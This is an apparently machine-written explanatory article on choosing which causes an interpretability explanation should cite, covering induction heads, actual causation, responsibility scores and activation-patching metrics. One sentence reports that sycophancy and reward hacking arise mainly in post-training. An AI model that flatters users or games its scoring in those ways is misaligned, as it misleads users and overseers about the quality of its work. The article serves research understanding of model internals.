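# Choosing which causes an interpretability explanation should cite: training signals, components and activations

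## What an explanation of a model's output can cite

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by naming their causes. For a language model, a program that continues a text one piece at a time, these causes include the words of the prompt, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, and the texts and rewards that shaped the network during training. There are billions of such causes and an explanation can cite only a few, so the main difficulty is choosing which ones to include.

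### From prompt to next token

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at every position in the text. Each later part of the network reads the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

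$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ holds the looked-up vectors and the two terms in the bracket are what layer $k$ adds. The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for any one prompt comes close to a simple rescaling.

The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. At each position $t$ a head computes three short vectors from the stream, a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and then

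$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O\sum_{t'}A_{t,t'}\,v_{t'}$$

The dot product measures how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $t'$, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each of these short vectors. The softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. The matrix $W_O$ then maps the weighted average of the values back to the stream's full size, and the head adds the result to the stream at $t$. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the token at $t'$ when $A_{t,t'}$ is large. In a model that generates text from left to right, $t'$ can only be $t$ or an earlier position.

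The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons.

At the last position, the network takes the dot product of the final stream with each vocabulary token's output vector. These dot products are the logits, and another softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also approximately a sum, to which every head and MLP block adds a positive or negative amount.

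The weights are the entries of the network's matrices, and they stay the same across prompts. The activations are the values the network computes on a particular prompt, such as queries, attention patterns and neuron values. Together, the weights and the prompt determine the activations and the logits.

### How training sets the weights

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of existing text, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came. Each training step moves the weights $\theta$ a small way in the direction that lowers the loss on an example $z$:

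$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^t)$$

Here $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Real training runs follow the same basic method but average over batches of examples and use more elaborate update rules.

Later training stages often use rewards. The model produces an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a person or a program gives it a score $r$, and in the simplest version the update is $\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. This update makes the answer more probable if the score is positive and less probable if it is negative. These stages matter for explanation because some behaviours start there. Barez and colleagues say that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring) arise mainly in post-training.

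A training signal is something in training that changes the weights, such as an example, a label, a reward or a term of the loss. The signals are gone once training ends, so they can affect a later output only through the weights.

### One prediction and its causes

If a letter mentions "Marta Quill" and "Marta" appears again some lines later, a language model will very likely continue with "Quill". In the general pattern, the prompt contains A B, then other text, then A, and the model predicts B. For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token.

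*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the stream at "Quill" carries a trace of "Marta". In the later one, the induction head, the query at the second "Marta" matches keys that carry such a trace. The induction head therefore attends to "Quill", and its output raises that token's logit.

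Few heads behave like this. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ran open models on random sequences and measured how much attention each head gave to the tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads (roughly thirty) scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the two heads work together. The prompt is A B C D A, and we want to explain the logit of B minus the logit of C. At the final A, the induction head's query has a match of 4 with the position of B and 0 with the other four positions. The softmax gives B a weight of $e^4/(e^4+4)\approx 0.93$ and each of the others about 0.02. If full attention to a token adds 3.3 to its logit, the head raises B's logit relative to C's by about 3.0. If the rest of the network adds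 another 0.5, B leads by 3.5. B would then have a probability of 97% if B and C were the only options.

So why B? Several answers are true.

- "A B" stands earlier in the prompt.
- On this prompt the previous-token head wrote a trace of A into the position of B, and the induction head put 93% of its attention there. These are facts about activations.
- The weights of the two heads are such that a repeated token produces this match, whatever the token happens to be.
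- The training text contained a great deal of repetition (names, quotations, boilerplate), and gradient steps on it favoured weights that predict repeats. "Marta Quill" need not have appeared in it even once.

The last answer is the least certain because supporting it requires experiments on training itself. However, Barez and colleagues cite work in which sharply focused attention depends on repetition in the training data.

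These answers are compatible because they describe successive stages of one process. Training produced the weights, the weights and the prompt together produced the activations, and the activations produced the logits. Interrupting this process at any stage removes most of B's lead. Without the previous-token head, nothing marks the position of B, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly, B and C get the same boost, and the lead drops from 3.5 to 0.5. Removing the induction head or changing the first A in the prompt to an E also reduces the lead to 0.5. Each of the three causes therefore accounts for 3.0 of the 3.5. These figures can add up to 9.0, more than the whole lead, because they are answers to separate what-if questions, not shares of the credit.

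Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, adopt the interventionist account of causation, a standard one in philosophy. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Whether a cause counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the system includes. If it includes the weights, training text is only an indirect cause of an output, because a different corpus that led to the same weights would lead to the same logits. In the toy example, the previous-token head is also an indirect cause of the logit, because everything it contributes to B's lead passes through the induction head.

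### Immediate and earlier causes

For someone writing an explanation, the largest gap in this chain is between the activations, which exist only while the network runs on the prompt, and the training signals, which may be months old. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) link the activations to the question of why a model did X on input Y, and the training signals to the question "why did the model develop this behavior?" They grant that the first question is useful for purposes such as product assurance and compliance, but consider it fundamentally limited as science. They argue that an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces, while an account of a finished model applies to one set of weights.

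That argument seems right as a claim about generality, but the induction head is still a cause of this particular "Quill". Evidence about one end of the causal chain also does not settle what happened at the other. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model (replacing its activation with an uninformative value) shows at most that the behaviour needs the head at that moment, not that the head's formation originally gave the model the ability.

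Even the question "which training examples were responsible?" can mean more than one thing. Data seen late in training has more influence than data seen early. One method estimates the effect an example would have if the corpus were shuffled and a model trained again, while another estimates the effect it had on this specific model in its actual training run. Biderman and colleagues say published work often confuses the two.

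### Why nobody wants the complete list

An explanation that cited every cause of an output would reproduce the whole network and its training corpus. For Llama-3-8B, it would include about eight billion weights, every activation on the prompt, and every document in the corpus, since each document moved the weights a little. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, so even a history that stopped there would have billions of entries. Considering the network alone, Millière and Buckner argue that one could in principle write a language model as a single enormous composite function, but that this description would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

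In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) draw on psychology to explain why people cite the mechanisms closest to an outcome. Real causal systems offer many paths to any outcome, and a complete explanation would be burdensome. Researchers have less need to stop at the closest mechanisms in a neural network, because they can intervene at any depth. Saphra and Wiegreffe name causal abstraction as a different way to simplify an explanation. It replaces the detailed causal model with a coarser one that remains faithful to it.

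The two-head explanation is a coarse model of this kind and omits some steps. Some researchers want a mechanistic explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the induction head is only one component on that path, so a full explanation would also have to show how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B.

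Models may also copy text by a second, parallel route. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases by meaning and work alongside the heads that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A surname has to be copied exactly, so the token-level heads are probably the right ones to cite for "Quill". For an ordinary phrase, an explanation that cites only those heads could leave out much of what produced the output.

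### Three attribution problems

Different research communities have built tools for different parts of the chain. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare three attribution problems. Feature attribution scores each feature, which here means an input variable such as a token or a pixel. Data attribution scores each training example. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as heads, neurons or whole layers. Each score is meant to measure how much that item contributed to the output. Zhang and colleagues claim that the three problems differ mainly in perspective and that most of the methods for them use the same three techniques.

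| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Blank out part of the input and run the model again | Remove an example and retrain | Replace an activation and let the run continue |
| Gradients | Take the slope of the output with respect to each input value | Compare the gradient on the training example with the gradient on the test prompt | Multiply the slope with respect to an activation by the size of the replacement |
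| Linear approximation | Fit a linear model to the outputs on many altered inputs | Fit one to the outputs of many models, each trained on a random subset | Fit one to the outputs with many different sets of components removed |

The methods are similar, but Zhang and colleagues concede that some methods fall outside the scheme, including those based on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into more interpretable parts. The compute required also differs enormously between types of cause. Testing an attention head by perturbation takes one more run of the model, while testing a training example takes another training run.

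Methods that share a technique also share its limitations. In the toy network, three methods give the previous-token head different scores, each correct for the quantity that method computes. Removing the head reduces B's lead by 3.0. A linear model fitted to all four combinations of the two heads (both present, either one missing, both missing) gives it a score of 1.5, because it adds nothing unless the induction head is also present. The gradient method gives it about 1.0. The induction head's attention is already at 93%, so a slightly better or worse match has little effect, and the slope at that point understates the effect of losing the match entirely.

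Comparing scores across columns is even riskier. Suppose the induction head scores 3.0 logits and the most influential document in the corpus scores 0.001 logits. We can't conclude that the head mattered more than training did, since the head wouldn't exist without training. The document is also one of a vast number, while the head is one of about a thousand. Zhang and colleagues leave for future research the question of when the different types of attribution support or contradict one another.

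Of the three columns, input features raise the fewest problems here. Everyone can read the prompt, and few would dispute that the earlier "Marta Quill" matters. For choosing between training signals, components and activations, the prompt is mainly useful for supplying a contrast, the alternative outcome in "why this rather than that". In the toy example, the contrast is a second prompt, E B C D A, which differs from the first by one token and reduces B's lead over C from 3.5 to 0.5. The explanation then has to account for the 3.0 difference, and the candidate causes are whatever in the network or its training makes that one token matter so much.

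## Stating the question and the criteria for choosing causes

A contrast can be a second prompt, like E B C D A, or a second answer to the same prompt. Given "Mary and John met in May. In June, John wrote to", a language model will probably continue with "Mary". Someone who asks why may mean "why Mary rather than John?" or "why a name rather than a verb?", since "John wrote to ask" is also grammatical.

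### Why this answer rather than another

Suppose each part of the network adds the following amounts to three logits (the numbers are invented).

| Part of the network | "Mary" | "John" | "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name head: raises every name in the prompt | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Other-person head: raises the name that occurs only once | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit | 10 | 7 | 1 |

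For "Mary rather than John", the target metric (the number to explain) is 10 − 7 = 3, and the other-person head supplies all of it. The name head adds more to "Mary" than any other part does, but it adds the same amount to "John", so its share is zero. For "a name rather than a verb", a reasonable metric is the average of the two names' logits minus the logit of "ask", which is 7.5. The name head supplies 5 of this, the other-person head 1.5 and the rest 1. Changing the question reverses the ranking of the two heads, even though the network is the same.

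Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed philosophical and psychological research on how people explain things to one another. He takes his terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who calls the outcome that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Lipton's Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the history of the foil. The name head fails this condition for "Mary rather than John" because "John" got the same boost. The head is still a cause of "Mary", but it is irrelevant to this question. Lipton adds that the fact and foil need largely similar histories. "Why Mary rather than a page of computer code?" is a poor question because the two outcomes differ in too many ways.

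Miller also reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish three kinds of contrast. Each one directs attention to a different part of a model's causal history:

- One object has one property rather than another. Here that means two possible answers to one prompt, and the relevant causes are components that treat the two answers differently.
- One object has a property that a second object lacks. With two prompts and one model, the weights are the same, so the difference must come from the words and the activations they produce.
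- One object has a property at one time and lacks it at another. With one prompt and two versions of a model, the words are the same, so the difference must come from the training signals between the two versions.

Much of the choice between training signals, components and activations therefore depends on the foil. If the questioner doesn't name one, the explainer has to ask or guess. Lipton thinks "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, because answering it means giving every cause of P. Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil. On their view, a person who asks out of curiosity how a fact came about wants an unbroken causal chain.

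### What the explanation is for

Suppose the model had written "John" instead, and a company had sent the resulting letter to the wrong person. An engineer who wants to predict further errors needs a condition they can check in advance, such as one name occurring three times. Someone repairing the model needs a cause they can change without damaging other behaviour, even if another cause contributed more. A lawyer assigning responsibility will look for a human decision, perhaps to train on badly labelled letters. A researcher who wants to understand the error needs the steps from the prompt to the wrong name.

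A study by Vasilyeva and colleagues, which Miller describes, supports the idea that the choice of explanation depends on its purpose. Participants had to find the causes of organisms' traits, sort the organisms into groups, or say what the traits were for, and they preferred the kind of explanation that suited their task.

The explainer also has to decide whether to explain one output or a general behaviour. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls claims about particular events actual causation ("David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer") and general claims type causation ("smoking causes lung cancer"). Evidence for one kind of claim can mislead about the other. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, yet it may determine the answer on any one prompt.

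### Necessary, sufficient and minimal causes

A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it; lawyers call this the but-for test. A cause is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome across a stated range of circumstances. A set of causes that passes one of these tests is minimal if removing any member would make it fail that test.

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation for such cases, and Halpern later simplified it. In his modified definition, applied to a network $M$ running on a prompt $u$, a set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is a cause of the outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold.

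1. On this prompt $X$ really has the values $x$, and $\varphi$ really happens.
2. There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables (possibly empty) with actual values $w$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents $\varphi$:

$$(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\;W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

When $W$ is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, the analyst may freeze other parts of the network, but only at their actual values. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed other variables to take values they never had.

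### Three toy networks

Three tiny networks show what this adds. Each has two inputs, A and B, which can be on (1) or off (0), and an output Y. The third network also has a backup component, D, which switches on only if B is on and A is off. The prompt turns both inputs on, and all three networks output 1.

| | Both needed | Either enough | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Y = min(A, B) | Y = max(A, B) | D = B × (1 − A), Y = max(A, D) |
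| Y with A off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y with B off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y with both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y with A off and D held at 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Causes under the modified definition | A; also B | A and B as a pair | A |

In the network that needs both A and B, each passes the but-for test, so each is a cause. In the network where either is enough, neither passes alone, and the only cause is the pair. Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause.

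In the backup network, A is the cause of the output, but switching A off leaves the output at 1 because D switches on. D was off on the actual prompt and contributed nothing. Freezing D at its actual value of 0 while switching A off lowers the output to 0, which shows that the output depends on A. B is not part of any cause, since no choice of frozen variables makes the output depend on it. Switching off a component can mislead researchers in real language models too, because some attention heads take over after researchers remove another.

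The either-enough and backup networks give the same output for all four combinations of inputs, so no experiment on the inputs alone could tell them apart. Their outputs have different causes, though, and an analyst has to intervene on D to find the difference.

The drawback of freezing D is that the backup network never has A off, B on and D off together on any input. Chockler and Halpern discuss this difficulty in *Responsibility and Blame*, using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. To show that her throw was the cause, one imagines that she doesn't throw and that Billy's rock still misses, although the story says his aim is perfect. Chockler and Halpern suggest that an analyst may want to rule out such unreasonable settings.

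Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the analyst lists. Halpern takes a case like the either-enough network and adds the variables "only A", "only B" and "both" between the inputs and the output. With "only A" and "only B" frozen at 0, switching off either input now changes the output, so A and B each count as a cause. He defends this result by arguing that someone who adds those variables cares how the outcome came about. Two analysts who divide the same neural network into different units can therefore reach different verdicts without either having made a mistake.

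### Degrees of responsibility

A definition of cause gives only a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility,

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single vote matters. After five of the other voters switch sides the score is 6 to 5, and the remaining votes for the winner are all decisive. So $k=5$, and each of the eleven voters has responsibility 1/6. If the actual score is 6 to 5, then $k=0$ and each of the six majority voters has responsibility 1.

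The scores add up to 11/6 in one vote and 6 in the other because they measure how close the outcome came to depending on each voter. A low score can therefore reflect redundancy, where any one of several causes would have been enough, rather than a weak contribution.

In the toy networks, A and B each score 1 when both are needed and 1/2 when either is enough. In the backup network, B scores 0. A scores 1 if the analyst may hold D at 0. Otherwise, A scores 1/2 because B must be switched off first.

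Responsibility uses the older definition of cause, which lets other variables take values they never had, so a single voter can be a cause of an 11–0 win. Under the modified definition, the causes are the 462 possible groups of six voters. But the older versions also have odd consequences. In an example Halpern repeats, a candidate wins 17–2. If a third candidate joins the ballot and gets no votes, the two people who voted for the loser become causes of the winner's victory.

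Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, treats responsibility as an attribution score for a classifier's input features. In his example, one feature scores 1 because changing it alone flips the label, while another scores 1/3 because changing it flips the label only after two other features have changed. He points out that such scores explain the output for a single input, not the classifier's general behaviour. Computing them exactly is intractable in general, even when all the features are binary.

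When the purpose is to hold people to account, Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. Similarly, if one of ten suppliers of training data sent corrupted labels, and all ten knew that one batch was bad but not whose, an explanation of the model's error would cite only that supplier, though all ten would bear some blame.

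### Departures from the normal

Freezing a variable gives the right answer for the backup network but can give a strange answer in other cases. Halpern discusses a story in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under the definition. That seems unreasonable, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

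With B on, the two cases have the same equations, with the antidote in place of A and "no poison" in place of D. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and there is no poison only if there is no antidote. If A is a cause and the antidote is not, the equations can't explain the difference. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that causation must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of defaults, which are assumptions about what normally happens.

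The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that people choosing among causes also tend to pick departures from the normal, which include broken rules as well as rare events. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals explain the explosion better than oxygen in the air, although both were necessary, because there is oxygen at every launch. He also describes a short story that Kahneman and Tversky gave to participants, in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. Its causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes. Participants who read that Jones had taken an unusual route mostly imagined him taking his normal one, while those who read that he had left early more often changed the time he left.

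An analyst of a neural network has to choose what counts as normal. One option is a component's average activation over ordinary prompts. An attention head that does the same thing on every prompt is then treated as a background condition, and a head with an unusual activation on the prompt being explained is treated as a cause to cite. This works well for explaining a surprising error, but badly for explaining why a model usually writes grammatical sentences, because the parts that cause this are behaving normally.

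### Stability, specificity and proportionality

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed three further ways to compare causes that all pass the basic tests.

A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. If removing the other-person head changes the answer on 95 of 100 similar prompts, citing that head is more informative than citing one whose removal changes the answer on only 5. Miller lists this property, which he calls robustness, among the criteria that affect how people choose explanations.

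A cause is more specific the more control it gives over which effect occurs. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but only the dial selects the station. Deleting a whole layer may stop the model from writing "Mary", but it may also stop it from writing anything sensible. If redirecting the other-person head from "Mary" to "Susan" makes the model write "Susan", the head is a more specific cause, like the dial.

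A proportional cause contains enough detail to account for the effect and no more. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card, "the card was red" is a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. For the model, "the head gave 93.17% of its attention to Mary" is too specific if 80% would have had the same effect, and "layer 20 caused it" is too broad if only one head in that layer caused the effect.

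Proportionality is especially useful for choosing among training signals. For "Quill", the abundance of repetition in the corpus is a more proportional cause than any single document, because the model would almost certainly have learned to copy repeated names without that document. For a rare fact that appears in only one document, that document would be the proportional cause.

### Explanatory virtues

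The criteria so far apply to causes. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose criteria for whole explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. They were responding to a case in which two research groups studying the same algorithmic task proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model.

They require an explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a causal chain step by step. They compare explanations that meet these requirements by their "explanatory virtues", which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later data. Simplicity can mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate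 it. Unification is the ability to connect observations that would otherwise need separate explanations.

A further virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ has it if no small edit would increase

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is accuracy and $k$ is a measure of complexity. Suppose "the model picks the name that occurs once" has a log accuracy of −4 and a complexity of 10, which gives −14. Adding an exception for names in quotation marks improves the log accuracy to −2 but raises the complexity to 13, so the total falls to −15 and the exception isn't worth adding. If the exception had improved the log accuracy to −0.5, the total would have risen to −13.5, and the original explanation would have needed revision.

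Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and falsifiability but poorly for unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely ask how circuits relate. They mention induction heads as a partial exception, since models reuse them for many tasks.

Simplicity is less clearly a sign of truth. "Either input is enough" is shorter than the correct description of the backup network, and it predicts the output perfectly for every input. Only data from interventions on D would count against it. Simplicity is therefore a safe guide only when the data already include interventions on the parts in question.

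### When the criteria conflict

The smallest explanation of one output may fail on another prompt. Suppose a model gives the right name when its heads together add enough logits to reach a threshold that varies by prompt. Head A adds 3 logits, and heads B and C add 2 each. An explanation is sufficient here if the heads it cites reach the threshold with the others removed.

| Prompt | Threshold | Active heads | Smallest sufficient sets |
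|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, B, C | A; B; C |
| 2 | 4 | A, B, C | A and B; A and C; B and C |
| 3 | 4 | A, C | A and C |

Any one of the heads is a minimal explanation of the output on prompt 1, so minimality gives no reason to prefer one over another. Only A and C together explain the outputs on all three prompts, so requiring stability across prompts makes the explanation larger but determines which heads to cite.

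The two criteria no longer conflict once the analyst has fixed the set of prompts. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines explanation relative to a chosen set of contexts $K$. The cited causes must guarantee the outcome in every context in $K$, and none may be superfluous. Wherever the cited causes and the outcome both occur, at least one of those causes must be part of an actual cause of the outcome. The sufficiency condition lets the uncited parts run as usual instead of removing them. An explanation covers a single output if $K$ contains one prompt, and comes closer to explaining a behaviour if $K$ contains many.

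These criteria can still leave ties. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) computed every minimal cause of neural networks' predictions under the modified definition, with yes-or-no input features as the candidates. They found more than one in 68.7% of the cases they tested. They recommend reporting all of them in an audit, because reporting only one can hide other, independent reasons for the prediction. This is feasible only for small problems. Their algorithm handled cases with up to 28 variables within three minutes each but finished only two-thirds of those with 30. Llama-3-8B has far more attention heads than that, so the algorithm probably couldn't find every minimal cause among them.

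Necessity can conflict with specificity. If two induction heads could each copy "Quill" alone, and both depend on the same previous-token head, only the previous-token head is necessary. Miller reports Lipton's argument that if either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow long at a certain temperature, the temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. This argument would favour citing the previous-token head. But that head marks the position after every token, while the induction heads select "Quill", so the pair of induction heads is a more specific answer to "why Quill rather than some other word in the letter?" An explanation with room for two causes should probably cite both the previous-token head and the pair.

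### How far the reader's purpose should decide

It is reasonable to let the reader's purpose settle such conflicts, because the criteria alone often leave ties and the formal definitions allow purpose to be considered. Bertossi says that the choice of variables open to intervention depends on the application, and Chockler and Halpern let the user choose the contexts. For example, an engineer who can change only the training data has little use for an explanation that names an attention head.

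The main argument against letting the choice of causes depend on who is asking is that a network computes its output in one particular way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. "Either input is enough" would satisfy a reader who cares only about the backup network's outputs, but it would still be wrong about how the network works.

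Choosing an explanation to suit its readers can also make it less accurate. Miller suggests that if the goal is to make people trust a system, a convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. He also describes experiments by Lombrozo in which people explaining a patient's symptoms tended to choose one disease over two, even when they had figures showing that the two together were more probable. The figures did weaken this preference.

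The objections to letting the reader's purpose decide what counts as a cause are strong, but they are much weaker against letting it decide which real causes to cite. The reader's purpose can reasonably determine the foil, the set of prompts and the level of detail. Experiments then determine whether a head or a training example made a difference, given those choices. The order matters because an analyst who chooses the foil after seeing the scores can make almost any component look important. In the "Mary" example, the name head's contribution is either 0 or 5, depending on the foil.

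## Measuring a component's effect by ablation and patching

With the prompt, the foil and the candidate causes fixed, an analyst can measure a component's effect by running the model twice.

1. Choose the target metric $m$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run the model on the prompt $x$ and record $m$.
3. Run it again on the same prompt, but overwrite the activation of component $c$ with a replacement value $a'$. Everything after $c$ computes as usual from the altered value.
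4. Subtract the second result from the first:

$$E_c(x)=m(x)-m(x\mid c\leftarrow a')$$

A positive effect means the component raised the metric. The experiment is an ablation if $a'$ is uninformative, and patching if $a'$ comes from another chosen prompt. Measuring all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes 145 runs per prompt, one unmodified run plus one for each head. The result depends on the metric, the replacement value and how the rest of the network responds to the change.

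### What each metric can hide

The usual metrics are the logit difference between answer and foil, the probability of the answer, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The last of these compares the whole distribution over next tokens before the intervention ($P$) and after it ($Q$):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The logits in the "Mary" example were 10 for "Mary", 7 for "John" and 1 for "ask". Suppose that "everything else" in that network includes an opposing head that lowers "Mary" by 2. If those three tokens are the only options and no other part reacts, removing one head at a time has these effects:

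| Head removed | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-person head | 3 | 45 points | 0.50 |
| Name head | 0 | 2 points | 0.02 |
| Opposing head | −2 | −4 points | 0.05 |

The logit difference excludes the name head's effect, as it should when the foil is "John", but it can also miss changes that matter. If an ablation raised the logit for "ask" to 12, the difference between the names would still be 3, although the model would no longer write a name. The difference can also grow either because the answer's logit rose or because the foil's fell. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this can lead to a false positive. If a run strongly favours the wrong answer, any intervention that damages the model and flattens its predictions will improve the difference. They advise checking the two logits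 separately.

Probability compresses effects near 0% and 100%. For example, the opposing head moves the logits two-thirds as far as the other-person head does, but it moves the probability less than a tenth as far, because "Mary" is already at 95%. Near 0%, this compression can hide a head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small supplies the last word of sentences in which Mary and John go out together and John then gives something to Mary. They found two heads that push against the right name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for these heads again by patching. Their altered prompts had already cut the right name's probability to 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 points. They detected both heads using the logit difference, but missed one using probability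 because it scored −2.2 points, just short of their cut-off of −2.7.

KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a head that supports the answer from one that opposes it. It also includes changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the question, which is an advantage when the questioner has no foil (a specific alternative answer) in mind.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the runs are done, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics give conflicting results. They favor it because each logit is close to a sum of the components' contributions. A head that adds 2 to a logit does so whatever the other heads do, but the same head might add 1 or 40 percentage points to the probability, depending on the other heads. They are wary of using accuracy to look for components because it misses effects that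 don't change the model's answer.

### What to put in place of the activation

Suppose a component's activation $h$ feeds an output $y=2h$. On one prompt $h=3$, so $y=6$, and the average of $h$ over prompts is also 3.

| Replacement value | New $y$ | Effect | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | How much does the output depend on the component being active at all? |
| Mean (3) | 6 | 0 | How much does it matter that this activation differs from the usual one? |
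| Value from another prompt (1) | 2 | 4 | How much would the output change if the component behaved as it did on that prompt? |

The three numbers don't conflict. If the other prompt is the foil, 4 is the effect to report. An effect of 0 under mean ablation shows only that the component can't explain why this output differs from a typical one.

Zero ablation is the simplest of these, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so they used means instead. The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Each of their test sentences repeats a name, so a mean over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is duplicated, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated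 names. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean over the whole pretraining distribution, which removes much more, including whatever is common to every prompt of a task.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt, then averages the measured effect over many draws. The component really produces every inserted value, but the effect varies a lot from draw to draw.

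Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x\mid c\leftarrow a),\,M(x)\big)$$

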